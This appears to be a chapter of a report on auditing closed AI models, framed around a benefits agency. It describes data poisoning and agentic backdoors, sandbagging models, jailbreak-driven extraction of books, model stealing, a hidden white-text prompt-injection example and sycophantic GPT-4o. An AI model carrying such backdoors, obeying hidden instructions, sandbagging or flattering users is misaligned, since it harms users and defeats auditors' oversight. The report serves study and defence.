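An auditor limited to queries did much better on simpler models. *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model* (Liu and Yang, 2026) used OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to audit models that predict how stroke patients will fare. Liu and Yang trained eight models on records from a large clinical trial. Each takes 25 facts about a patient and returns the risk either of death alone or of death or dependency within six months. They then made three flawed copies of each model. Of these 24 copies, eight underestimated the risk for a group of patients, eight reversed the effect of a known risk factor, and eight had a sudden jump in risk with no medical basis.

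Astra audited each model three times through a tool that returned only predictions. It found the planted flaw in 69 of the 72 runs on flawed models, or 96%. The three runs on each model always agreed, so Astra found 23 of the 24 flaws, a rate for which Liu and Yang give a 95% confidence interval of 80% to 99%. The flaw it missed was the weakest of the reversed risk factors.

It reported many other problems. Of the 1,089 reports that a program could check, 60% failed the test Liu and Yang had set in advance, which required an effect of a certain size in the model's average behaviour. Most of the failed reports described something real that was too small to pass or held for only some patients. About 15% of all 1,089 described something the program could not find in the model at all.

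Astra listed at least one problem in 21 of the 24 runs on clean models, so a hospital that rejected every model with a reported problem would have rejected nearly all the clean ones. The order of the list was more informative, since the planted flaw came first in 68 of the 69 successful runs. But the lists for clean models also had a first item, and in 11 runs that item was something the program could not find.

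Astra's instructions did not mention planted flaws, but they named the three kinds of problem to look for, which made the task easier than a real audit in one important respect. A script that Liu and Yang wrote to find those three kinds of problem found all 24 flaws without using a language model.

The study does not compare detection with and without the weights, because Astra had the weights of only two models and both were clean. For those two, Liu and Yang compared how closely Astra's written description reproduced the model's predictions. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, the description scored 0.951 with the weights and 0.947 without.

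In their companion study, *Computation, not weight access*, Liu and Yang (2026) planted relationships between inputs and risk in networks of up to 38,401 weights trained on simulated patients. When Astra could run calculations, it found the planted relationship in all 27 runs with the weights and in all 12 with queries alone. With the weights but no calculation tool, it became unreliable once networks reached about 3,500 weights. For these networks, detection depended more on the ability to run calculations than on access to the weights.

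GPT-3 has over four million times as many weights as the largest of those networks, but size is probably not the only obstacle to repeating these results on a foundation model. A stroke model takes 25 numbers and returns one, so an auditor can change one input at a time and measure the effect. The benefits agency's model takes any text a claimant might submit and returns a letter that somebody has to judge. The planted flaws in the stroke models also affected a far larger share of cases than a secret trigger would. The underestimated groups made up 6% to 13% of patients, so 100 randomly chosen patients would almost certainly include several members of these groups.

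The 96% detection rate is therefore weak evidence about foundation models, but the method of checking reports should work for them too. When an auditor reports a problem based on queries, anyone with the same access can test the report with more queries. The agency could ask a language model to look for suspicious patterns in its draft letters, then have a program check for each pattern in letters drafted from new test claims. The agency would still need someone to decide which confirmed patterns matter.

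### How much poisoned data an attacker needs

Auditing games begin with a model in which a research team has planted a flaw. Other experiments test how easily an outside attacker could introduce one through the training data.

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), Souly, Rando and colleagues trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion weights. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training data, meant to plant a mild flaw that made the model produce gibberish whenever a trigger appeared. No attack succeeded with 100 documents. With 250, the attack worked at every model size, even though the largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest.

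In the largest model, 250 documents were enough for the attack, although they made up only 0.00016% of the training text, compared with about 0.0035% in the smallest model. Earlier experiments had assumed that an attacker controls a fixed share of the training data. If success depended on that share, an attacker would have needed about 5,400 documents for the largest model, and more for a model with a bigger training set.

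This matters to an agency that cannot see the training data of the model it buys. If attackers needed to control a fixed share of that data, the size of a commercial training set would give some protection, and the agency could rely on it without inspecting anything. If they need a roughly constant number of documents, a larger training set does little to dilute those documents and gives attackers more places to put them. Protection then depends on how well the developer screens its data, which the agency cannot check for itself.

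Checking a model's training data can reveal tampering that queries miss. Lamerton and Roger tested models with a secret loyalty. Audits that queried the models found almost nothing unless the auditor knew whom the model favoured, but a check of the training data identified poisoned examples.

Buyers also have trouble finding out whether a known problem affects them. In *Mitigating Downstream Model Risks via Model Provenance*, Wang, Iranzad and colleagues (2024) looked for healthcare models built on PLIP, a medical-imaging model whose training data may have included illegal images. They identified four, and the process took more than 60 hours. They could read published papers about those models, whereas a customer of a closed model often has no comparable record of what went into it.

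Souly and colleagues' finding about 250 documents comes only from models less than a tenth the size of GPT-3. They did not test whether the flaw would survive the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant. In a related experiment, a trigger made a model switch from English to German, but further training on clean data gradually weakened the effect. They also left open whether an attacker would need more documents to plant a complicated or harmful behaviour.

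Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, planted a more harmful flaw, which made an AI agent issue an attacker's command on the user's computer. The flaw survived later training in models of up to 4 billion weights. In the largest model, with the more effective of two triggers, the agent issued the command at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7% of test prompts. Ordinary capability tests did not reveal the flaw. After their initial training, the poisoned models of that size averaged 58.5%, compared with 58.3% for an unpoisoned one.

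However, that attack used about 500,000 poisoned documents, or 0.1% of the training text, which is far more than 250. When Hu and colleagues did a single training run with only 2,500 poisoned documents and the less effective trigger, the command appeared on 1.4% of prompts. That rate is still serious for a command that could give an attacker control of a computer, but the result suggests that the figure of 250 does not apply to every kind of behaviour.

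The evidence about model size is mixed. Hu and colleagues found that their attack grew stronger as models got larger. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) found the opposite for a milder behaviour, a preference for one company over its competitor. After later training, about 40% of the effect remained in a model with 65 million weights, but less than 15% in one with 709 million. The two studies planted different behaviours and trained their models differently, and their largest models had only 4 billion and 1.3 billion weights, so they cannot settle which trend would hold for the largest commercial models.

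### From planted flaws to natural ones

Many of the flaws that worry regulators would arise by accident during training, and the detection rate for planted flaws could overestimate or underestimate how often these would be found. It could be an overestimate because builders usually plant a flaw through a short period of extra training on a narrow subject. Sheshadri and colleagues cite evidence that such training changes a small, recognisable part of the model's internals. A flaw that developed gradually throughout training might be harder to find.

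The rate could also be too low, because a red team tries to avoid detection. Taylor and colleagues point out that their red team trained models directly to sandbag, as a malicious developer might, and that this may be harder to detect than sandbagging that arises by accident. A model that began sandbagging without such training might reveal it in its written reasoning, but it might also adapt to attempts to expose it, which would make it harder to catch.

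Results also vary a great deal with how the models were built. Across all the tools in AuditBench, the agent averaged 51.3% on the easiest group of models and 22.2% on the hardest, even though both groups had the same 14 behaviours. Nobody knows which group a commercial model most resembles.

The answer key in these experiments is also incomplete, because a red team knows about the flaw it planted but may not know about flaws the model already had. Sheshadri and colleagues did not remove Llama's existing quirks, so an agent that correctly reported one would have earned no credit. Nobody had planted flaws in the clean stroke models, but they were trained on data from real patients, and some of the problems Astra reported in them passed the check.

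Finally, games with planted flaws cannot show how common natural flaws are, which a buyer needs to know to interpret a clean audit. Suppose that 1 model in 100 has a serious hidden flaw. An audit finds such flaws 58% of the time, the best rate in AuditBench, and wrongly flags one sound model in five. Among 1,000 models, it would catch about 6 of the 10 flawed ones and flag 198 sound ones. A model that passed would still have about a 0.5% chance of being flawed, compared with 1% before the audit. If 1 model in 5 were flawed before the audit, that 0.5% would be about 12%. Auditing games can estimate the detection rate and, if they include sound decoys, the false positive rate. Estimating the share of models that are flawed requires other evidence, such as records of problems with models in use.

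## Attacks that need only the interface

Researchers have documented some of the problems with deployed models by attacking commercial services through the interface, with roughly the access of a paying customer. Developers of closed models try to keep their training data and weights private and to prevent harmful use. Outsiders have partly defeated each of these protections, though they have learned far more about what the models can do than about the weights.

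### Text from the training data

A language model can memorise passages of its training data and reproduce them word for word. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2023), in *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*, first measured this on open models, where they could compare the output with the published training data. Memorised passages made up between 0.16% and 1.4% of the generated text, depending on the model.

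Training ChatGPT to act as an assistant hid the text it had memorised but did not remove it. The chatbot, then running the GPT-3.5 Turbo model, seemed to have memorised almost nothing until researchers found a kind of prompt that made it stop responding like a chatbot and produce ordinary internet text. It then emitted training data 150 times as often. The researchers recovered more than 10,000 passages for $200 in query fees and estimated that further queries could yield over ten times as many.

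OpenAI kept the training data secret, so Nasr and colleagues assembled nine terabytes of public web text and compared the model's outputs with it. They counted an output as training data only if at least 50 tokens (words or parts of words) in a row matched the text. Other people noticed the same odd behaviour that summer but didn't realise they were looking at training data. Nasr and colleagues told OpenAI about the flaw on August 30, 2023, and waited 90 days before publishing. The attack did not work on any other commercial model they tried.

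In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tried to recover whole books from four commercial models released in 2025. They gave each model the opening words of a book, asked it to continue, and kept asking for more. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 complied immediately. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1 refused, so the researchers used an automated jailbreak that tried variations of the request until one worked.

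The researchers counted only passages of at least 100 nearly verbatim words, in the same order as in the book. Even a model that predicted each next word correctly half the time would produce 100 particular words in a row only about once in 10^30 attempts, so a passage of that length is strong evidence that the text was in the model's training data. The table gives the results for the first Harry Potter novel, with costs that exclude the jailbreak.

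| Model | Jailbreak attempts | Share of the book recovered | Longest passage | Query cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 258 | 95.8% | 6,658 words | $119.97 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | None needed | 76.8% | 9,070 words | $2.44 |
| Grok 3 | None needed | 70.3% | 6,337 words | $8.16 |
| GPT-4.1 | 5,179 | 4.0% | 821 words | $1.37 |

The researchers tried 13 books, choosing mainly ones that an open model had memorised heavily. Most attempts recovered 10% or less of the book, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet reproduced four books almost whole, two of them still in copyright in the United States. The method failed on all four models for one of the 13 books. As expected, it also failed for a control novel published after the models' training data ended.

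Ahmed and colleagues warn repeatedly against using such results to rank the companies' protections. They tuned the settings separately for each service and mostly report a single run. GPT-4.1's refusal to continue at the end of the first chapter doesn't show that it had memorised only that chapter. It sometimes complied with a request it had refused earlier, and the researchers recovered more text when they started afresh at each chapter.

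Ahmed and colleagues notified all four companies on September 9, 2025. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI acknowledged the message. When the 90-day waiting period ended in December, the procedure still worked on some of the services. By then Anthropic had removed Claude 3.7 Sonnet from its chat product, but the researchers do not attribute the removal to their findings.

These results matter in court. In two United States copyright cases, the judges noted that the plaintiffs had presented no compelling evidence that the models could reproduce their works. In a case against OpenAI, a German court ruled that memorised text inside a model can itself be an infringing copy. That ruling was under appeal when Ahmed and colleagues wrote.

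An outsider who extracts training data from a model gets evidence about that data that would otherwise have to come from the developer's records. Failed attempts prove little, because a different prompt might have worked. If the benefits agency's supplier had fine-tuned the model on old claim files, a few failed attempts to extract a claimant's details would not show that the details were safe. Nasr and colleagues advise against training and deploying language models for privacy-sensitive uses without extreme safeguards.

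### One layer of the weights

A model's answers can also reveal something about its weights. To choose the next token, a language model condenses the text so far into a list of h numbers, where h is the model's width. The final layer, a table of weights W, turns those numbers into one score for every token in the vocabulary, and a standard formula turns the scores into probabilities. The vocabulary is much larger than the width. For example, the 7-billion-weight version of LLaMA has a width of 4,096 and a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens.

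Since the model computes all 32,000 scores from only 4,096 numbers, the scores cannot vary independently. In a toy model with a width of 2 and a vocabulary of three tokens, the final layer might use the two hidden numbers as the scores of the first two tokens and their sum as the score of the third. Three prompts might then give the scores (2, 3, 5), (1, 4, 5) and (6, 1, 7). The third score is always the sum of the other two, so an observer who saw only the scores could work out that the model computed all three from two numbers.

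The rank of a matrix is the largest number of its columns that are independent, meaning that none is a sum of multiples of the others. If H contains the hidden numbers for many prompts, one column per prompt, then the matrix of scores is Q = W × H, and its rank cannot exceed h, the model's width. An outsider can therefore find the width by collecting scores for varied prompts until new columns stop increasing the rank. Because computers round their calculations, in practice the outsider looks for a sharp drop in how much each further dimension contributes.

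Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) applied this idea to commercial services in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*. None of these services showed customers the full list of scores, but some returned the probabilities of the few most likely tokens and let customers make chosen tokens more or less likely. By combining these two features, the researchers could reconstruct the rest of the scores.

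With OpenAI's permission, the researchers found the widths of two older models, ada (1,024) and babbage (2,048), and recovered the final layer of both for under $20. They could not recover the exact weights, because many combinations of W and H produce the same scores, but their version closely matched the real layer once they allowed for this. They also found the widths of two versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo, for about $200 and $800. OpenAI confirmed both widths and asked the researchers not to publish them. Recovering the final layers of those two models would have cost an estimated $2,000 and $8,000, but the researchers did not attempt it, to protect the weights.

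The final layer is a small part of a model, with about 131 million weights, or 2% of the total, in the LLaMA version above. Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to reach the layers beneath it and no immediate practical use for the stolen layer, although a model's width is a clue to its total size, which many developers keep secret. *The Geometry of Last-Layer Model Stealing* (2026) looks one layer deeper and finds that outputs can reveal a bottleneck there, where the model compresses information into fewer numbers than its width suggests.

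OpenAI and Google changed their interfaces after Carlini and colleagues warned them, which blocked the attack or made it more expensive. One defence the researchers had suggested was to prohibit using both features in the same request, since combining them makes the attack about ten times cheaper. Such restrictions can also affect honest auditors, who go from grey-box to black-box access if they lose output probabilities.

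### Copying a model's abilities through ordinary accounts

Carlini and colleagues left open whether their attack was a greater threat to developers than distillation. In 2026 the developers' public complaints were about distillation, which needs only the model's answers, not output probabilities or special settings. Developers also distil their own models to make cheaper versions. Liu (2026) reports in *Are China's 'AI tigers' cheating?* that most leading providers of closed models forbid customers to distil them.

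In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. It attributed over 13 million to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and over 150,000 to DeepSeek. Some prompts asked Claude to write out its reasoning step by step, which would give another model worked examples to learn from. Others had Claude grade answers against a set of criteria, so that a model in training could learn from the grades.

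Anthropic later made larger allegations about Alibaba. Lawfare's *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* reports that Anthropic accused operators affiliated with the company of generating 28.8 million exchanges through more than 25,000 accounts between April 22 and June 5. In September, according to the Indian news site ThePrint, Anthropic attributed more than 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba and said it had disrupted attacks from seven Chinese laboratories in all. The two periods overlap, so adding the totals could count some exchanges twice.

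The volume from each account need not look suspicious. In the June figures, each account averaged about 26 exchanges a day, while the benefits agency drafts over 300 letters a day. Individual prompts can look innocent too. One of Anthropic's examples is a request for careful data analysis, which any business might send. Anthropic says it uncovered the campaigns by seeing tens of thousands of similar prompts across hundreds of coordinated accounts. Only a company that can compare many customers' traffic could notice that pattern.

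Other American developers made similar complaints. OpenAI sent a memo about DeepSeek and other Chinese companies to a committee of the US House of Representatives in February. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic accuses DeepSeek, other Chinese AI developers of 'industrial-scale' copying* notes that OpenAI, unlike Anthropic, had not backed its accusations with a detailed explanation. Google described attempts to extract Gemini's abilities, according to Just Security, a law and policy journal.

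The US government then made the same accusation. In an April memo, the White House accused foreign groups, mainly in China, of deliberate campaigns to copy American models, as Axios reported in *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). On September 8, three US security agencies issued an advisory naming six Chinese companies. The advisory listed the models each company targeted and how it disguised its requests, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*. The agencies called distillation the core of the companies' development strategy, according to CyberScoop, a cybersecurity news site.

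The Chinese embassy in Washington called the White House claim "pure slander", PC Gamer reported. The embassy also said that Beijing attached great importance to protecting intellectual property, according to TechRadar. CNN asked all three companies for comment when Anthropic made its accusations in February. Liu wrote that DeepSeek had not yet responded publicly to OpenAI's earlier allegations.

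Outsiders can verify little of this. Anthropic says it identified the companies from internet addresses, account metadata and, in some cases, information from industry partners. It also says it traced the DeepSeek accounts to specific researchers and matched MiniMax's activity to the company's published product plans. Outsiders can't check that match without the account records, which are private. Anthropic also has an interest in the conclusion, since it competes with the accused companies and used the campaigns to argue for chip export controls it already supported.

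The government advisory is independent support only if the agencies had evidence beyond the developers' own records. Its figures are also too imprecise to be much of a check on Anthropic's. eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* gives the total only as millions of requests and billions of tokens.

Even an accurate count of exchanges would not show how much the copying helped. Twenty million exchanges might account for most of a new model's programming skill or add little to what its developer could already do. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) notes that the disclosures do not measure how large a role distillation plays in China's AI sector. An investigator could verify the count from the provider's logs without seeing any weights, but would probably need the accused company's training records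 to find out what the copying achieved.

### How long safeguards last under expert attack

An attacker who misuses a model wants its help and has no need to copy it. Specialists at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, try to break models' safeguards and share what they find with the developers. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (May 2026) reported that the team had recently taken about six hours to get hacking tips from OpenAI's newest version of ChatGPT.

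Davies (2025) reported in a December talk, *State of Jailbreaks*, that the time needed to jailbreak some models had risen from 10 minutes to 7 hours over six months. The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* gives a similar ratio, a 40-fold difference in expert effort between two models released six months apart. The institute had still broken every system it had tested by the time of the talk.

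The time an attack takes depends heavily on what the attacker asks for. On one model, the team needed about 5 hours to get help with biological misuse but only about 10 minutes for other kinds of harmful content. A single figure for a model may therefore describe only the subject its developer guards most closely. The tests that produced the figures of seven hours in 2025 and six hours in 2026 may also have covered different subjects as well as different models, so the two figures don't show that progress has stalled.

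In Davies's data, general capability explained only about 10% of the variation in models' resistance to jailbreaks. Davies credits improvements in resistance to developers' effort and investment, for example in separate classifiers that flag harmful conversations. Attack methods are also improving. In February 2026 the AI Security Institute announced an automated technique for generating jailbreaks that work against the best-defended systems.

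These times measure how long an expert takes to find a jailbreak. Using one that somebody else has shared may take minutes, so once a method spreads, a seven-hour search time no longer protects the model, and attackers can use the method until the developer blocks it. A real attacker might also lose an account partway through the search, which would make finding a jailbreak harder than it was for the expert.

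### Instructions hidden in what the model reads

Unlike a jailbreak, a prompt injection can work through an innocent user, because the hostile instruction is hidden in a web page, email or file that the model reads for the user. Suppose a claimant sends a benefits agency a doctor's letter containing a line in white type on a white background that tells the agency's model to describe the medical evidence as conclusive. The clerk sees an ordinary letter, but the model may also receive the hidden line.

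The attack works because a language model has no strict separation between commands and data. It receives the supplier's standing instructions, the clerk's request and the doctor's letter as one sequence of tokens, and its response depends on the whole sequence. Training a model to follow a chain of command, as OpenAI does, makes it less likely to obey a stray instruction but cannot rule it out.

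Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) lists prompt injection among the methods of opportunistic criminals, who use it against software that connects language models to other services.

The agency cannot retrain a closed model to resist such instructions or examine its activations for signs that it is following them. The agency's tests cannot cover every instruction an attacker might choose. Suppose the model ignores 99% of hidden instructions and 100 claimants a month include one. The chance that at least one succeeds in a given month is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%.

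The agency is therefore safer if it assumes that some injections will succeed and limits the damage they can do. The model that reads uploaded files doesn't need permission to send letters or change records. The payment amount can come from the agency's calculation software, and a simple program can reject any draft that gives a different figure. The agency can also show the clerk all the text the model received, including hidden lines.

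None of these measures requires access to the model's internals, and they still work if the provider replaces the model. They make the system less convenient, since every permission the agency withholds leaves more work for its staff. They also miss some attacks, such as a draft that states the right amount but exaggerates the medical evidence, which only a careful clerk would notice. An agency running an open-weight model would need similar precautions, because reading the weights cannot yet guarantee that a model will ignore hidden instructions.

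### Monitoring and account bans

Anthropic's misuse report describes operations that the company says it disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, including espionage, fraud and the surveillance of dissidents. One group, which Anthropic links to Russian state espionage, used AI at every stage of a campaign against more than 20 organisations. When security products detected the group's malware, its AI agents rebuilt the malware until it escaped detection. Anthropic says it used what it learned from these cases to strengthen its safeguards, and shared intelligence with authorities and other companies where appropriate.

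If the group had run an open-weight model on its own computers, the model's developer could not have examined the group's requests or closed its account. Davies also reports that open-weight models were about 15 times easier to compromise than closed ones.

Monitoring doesn't necessarily catch attackers before they do harm. The same espionage group stole more than 300,000 national identity records from a government technology authority in North Africa. Bans are also less effective when a provider can't reliably link an account to the person using it. In another case, criminals stole a company's access key for an AI service and used it for about three weeks to attack other organisations. The same could happen to a customer such as the benefits agency, so it has reason to check its usage records and cap its spending.

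Organised groups can open more accounts. Anthropic says one reseller network in the distillation campaigns ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once, mixed the copying with other customers' requests, and replaced accounts as Anthropic banned them. Anthropic alleged 16 million exchanges in February and 151 million in September for Alibaba alone. The increase could mean that bans failed to discourage the copying, that detection improved, or both, but the published totals are not enough to tell which.

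Stricter identity checks would make banned accounts harder to replace but would also put off some legitimate customers. Toner (2026) described this trade-off in testimony to the US Senate Judiciary Committee and said the leading American companies had had "mixed success" in detecting and preventing misuse. The companies' own reports cannot show how much misuse they overlook. Anthropic describes its cases as the most notable it has found, so they are not a representative sample.

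Distillation can also put a closed model's abilities beyond monitoring, if a competitor copies them and releases the resulting model as open weights. Anthropic argues that such copies are unlikely to retain the original's safeguards.

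## Undisclosed changes in the model behind an interface

The control that lets a provider block an attacker also lets it change the service for every other customer. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) defines a silent update as one that materially affects what users see and that the provider has not publicly disclosed.

### How a service changes under one name

A provider can train a model further and serve the result under the old name. DeepSeek has served several successive versions of its model under the name deepseek-chat since May 2024. It disclosed an upgrade in its changelog, but software that called deepseek-chat got the new model without any change to its code.

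Providers can also save money by compressing a model through quantization, which stores each weight with fewer bits. Going from 16 bits to 4 bits per weight shrinks a model with 70 billion weights from about 140 gigabytes to 35, and the rounding changes some of its answers. A provider can also change the hidden instructions, the filters or the router without changing the weights.

Any of these changes can invalidate a customer's earlier tests. The benefits agency's upper bound of 0.3% on serious errors applied only to the version of the service tested in the trial. Suppose the true rate was 0.1% and compression raises it to 1%. The agency would then get about 100 drafts with serious errors a month instead of 10, and it could not detect the increase from its trial report.

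Facchini (2026), in *Auditing a Moving Target*, measured how test results go out of date. Language models decided whether to invest in a start-up, and how much, based on a pitch in which only the founder's name and university varied. Facchini audited four models in September 2025. A year later, the providers had retired two of them and withdrawn a third from the access route used for the audit. The fourth was still available under the same name and still favoured founders from elite universities, but the advantage had shrunk to about four fifths of its original size. A regulator relying on the 2025 figure would have overestimated the bias. For comparison, New York City accepts a bias audit of hiring software for up to a year.

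### The 2023 study of ChatGPT

*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023), an early study of such changes, compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 on the same questions. In one task, the models had to reason step by step about whether a number was prime, and were tested on 500 primes and 500 composite numbers. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 84.0% to 51.1%, while GPT-3.5's rose from 49.6% to 76.2%. GPT-4's average answer shrank from 638 characters to about 4 because the June version skipped the reasoning and gave only a verdict.

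The first version of the study used only primes, and GPT-4's score fell from 97.6% to 2.4%, as Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time* reported. *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, a reply to that version, objected that the test had measured a change in behavior rather than ability. It found that, on 500 composite numbers, the March version almost always guessed "prime" and the June version almost always guessed "composite". A model that always answers "composite" scores 0% on primes and 50% on an even mix, regardless of its arithmetic ability.

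The revised study supports this objection for June, when GPT-4 called about 99% of the numbers composite. The March result fits less well. If GPT-4 recognised 97.6% of the primes in March, its overall score of 84.0% means that it also got about 70% of the composites right, which it could not have done by always guessing "prime". However, Chen and colleagues drew their composites from all those between 1,000 and 20,000, more than half of which are even, whereas the reply excluded any number with a factor below 30. The March version probably recognised easy composites and guessed on the hard ones.

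The distinction between behavior and ability matters when someone accuses a provider of making its model worse, but it matters less to a customer whose software depends on the old behavior. For example, the June version of GPT-4 also added ordinary text to its code, so a program that ran the output directly would have failed even if the code was correct.

Chen and colleagues compared two date-stamped versions that OpenAI offered at the same time. Their results show how much two versions can differ, but do not show that OpenAI secretly changed either one.

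### Comparing a service with a trusted copy

*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) presents a statistical test for undisclosed model changes. The tester sends the same prompts to the service and to a trusted copy of the model, collects several answers from each, and calculates whether both sets could plausibly have come from the same distribution. Several answers are needed because a language model chooses its words partly at random, so even the genuine model's answers vary.

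Suppose the agency had a trusted copy and prompted the copy and the service ten times each for a one-word recommendation on the same claim. The trusted copy returns "approve" nine times and "refuse" once, while the service returns "approve" three times and "refuse" seven times.

1. The agency compares every pair of answers from the trusted copy. Of the 45 pairs, 36 match, or 80%.
2. It does the same for the service, where 24 of the 45 pairs match, or 53%.
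3. It compares each answer from the copy with each answer from the service. Of these 100 pairs, 34 match.
4. It adds the first two shares and subtracts twice the third: 0.80 + 0.53 − 2 × 0.34 = 0.65. If both sets came from the same distribution, answers would match across the sets about as often as within them, and the result would usually be close to 0.
5. It shuffles all 20 answers, deals them into two piles of ten, and repeats the calculation many times. Only about 2% of these random deals give a result of 0.65 or more.

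By the usual 5% standard, the agency would conclude that the service and the trusted copy behave differently. For longer answers, the test counts the positions where two answers have the same word or character. In simulations with 25 prompts and an average of ten samples per prompt, it detected compression and hidden watermarks with a median success rate of 77.4%.

In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues then tested 31 commercial endpoints, each serving one of four Llama models from Meta and run by one of nine companies. Eleven gave outputs detectably different from those of Meta's published weights. Each audit cost less than a dollar. Perplexity's version of the smallest model, Llama-3 8B, was about as far from the original as GPT-3.5 Turbo was. All of Together AI's endpoints passed. Gao and colleagues disclose that Liang co-founded the company and state that no provider saw the results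 before publication.

A wrongly implemented setting could cause a failed test as easily as deliberate compression of the model, so a failure does not prove bad faith. The answers may also be no worse, since differences in output on programming tasks were only moderately correlated with differences in accuracy.

The method requires a trusted copy of the model. Gao and colleagues had one because Meta publishes Llama's weights, but customers of a closed model do not. They can compare the service's current answers with its earlier ones, which may reveal that something changed but cannot show whether the earlier version was the one the provider had advertised.

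*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) describes a cheap way to watch for changes. The customer repeatedly sends a one-token prompt and records the probabilities that the service reports for a one-token answer. This can detect a single step of fine-tuning, but only 23% of the reachable endpoints on OpenRouter, a large gateway, returned these probabilities. The method in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) needs only the answers. Both methods show only that the model has changed, and either signal would give the agency a reason to rerun its 1,000 claims.

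### Providers that use a cheaper model

A provider that bills for one model and runs another has a motive to hide the change. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) examines how such a provider might avoid detection. For instance, the provider could send only a random share of requests to the substitute, or recognise standard test questions and answer those with the genuine model.

Random mixing is hard to detect because most answers still come from the advertised model. If a cheaper model wrote one in ten of the agency's letters, it would write 1,000 a month, and they might all look normal. Honest providers also run the same model differently, for example by allowing more or less randomness, so a test has to tolerate some differences. *API-TAIL* (2026), a paper from TokenRhythm Technologies, adjusted model equality testing and another existing method to allow for this variation. After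 the adjustment, neither method could detect 10% substitution from 200 requests.

The paper's own method calculates how surprising each answer would be if the claimed model had written it. It corrects for shifts that affect the whole batch, then counts the answers that still stand out. With 200 requests, it detected 10% substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 set-ups, and it wrongly flagged each honest endpoint at most 7% of the time. In one set-up, where the substitute was the previous release of the same model, it almost never detected the substitution. The calculation requires the claimed model's weights, so customers of closed models cannot use it.

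Outsiders can check an unofficial reseller by comparing its answers with those from the developer's own service. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) identified 17 "shadow APIs", which sell indirect access to models such as GPT-5, often at lower prices or in regions that the developers exclude. Researchers had used these services in 187 academic papers. The study tested 24 endpoints at three popular resellers. At 11 of those endpoints, the answers had a statistical fingerprint closer to a different model than to the one advertised. At two resellers, "GPT-5" most resembled GLM-4-9B, a small open-weight model. In a trial with known models, the fingerprint method wrongly flagged 3% of cases without a substitution and missed 5% of substitutions, so a mismatch is good evidence but not proof.

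The largest loss of accuracy was in Gemini 2.5 Flash, which answered 83.82% of medical exam questions correctly through Google's own service but only about 37% through each of the three resellers, although its fingerprint matched at all three. Zhang and colleagues could not establish the cause. Even a correct identity check therefore does not guarantee that the model will perform as it did in an earlier test.

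Safety results also changed. Under one jailbreak, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 0.90 for harmfulness through Google and about 0.67 through the resellers. Anyone testing it through a reseller would have underestimated the risk of the official model. The reseller figures come from three services that Zhang and colleagues chose partly for their popularity, and do not cover authorised resellers, such as the agency's supplier.

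### Two faults that the providers explained

Some changes are mistakes. On April 24, 2025, OpenAI began rolling out an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT, which had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The new version was sycophantic, meaning that it flattered users, endorsed their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives the company's early assessment that several changes combined to cause the problem, including a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

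Some of OpenAI's expert testers had noticed before the release that the model felt slightly off. But no test in the release process measured sycophancy, and the small group of users who tried the new version liked it, so OpenAI released it. User feedback and internal monitoring made the problem clear by Sunday, April 27. OpenAI changed the hidden instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours. Some users therefore had the faulty version for about five days.

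OpenAI did not announce the update in advance because it expected the effect to be subtle, and it later admitted that it had disclosed too little in its release notes. It published a detailed account on May 2. Outsiders had few ways to check what had changed. Fortune (2025) reported that a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator claimed to have used a trick to extract the model's hidden instructions and to have compared them with those used after OpenAI withdrew the update.

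The three faults at Anthropic lasted longer and affected only some requests. *A postmortem of three recent issues* (Anthropic, 2025) attributes them to the systems that run the company's Claude models.

| Fault | Models | Dates in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Some requests went to servers set up for much longer inputs | Sonnet 4 | August 5 until September 16 on Anthropic's own platform, although the fix began on September 4 |
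| Stray characters appeared in answers, such as Thai in a reply to an English question | Opus 4, Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4 | August 25 to 28 for the Opus models; until September 2 for Sonnet 4 |
| A software error sometimes discarded the most probable next word | Haiku 3.5, and possibly Sonnet 4 and Opus 3 | Late August until September 4 for Haiku 3.5; until September 12 for Opus 3 |

Users began complaining in early August, but Anthropic could not distinguish their reports from ordinary variation in feedback and did not investigate until late in the month. The company's tests had missed the problem, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Privacy controls also limited which conversations its engineers could read.

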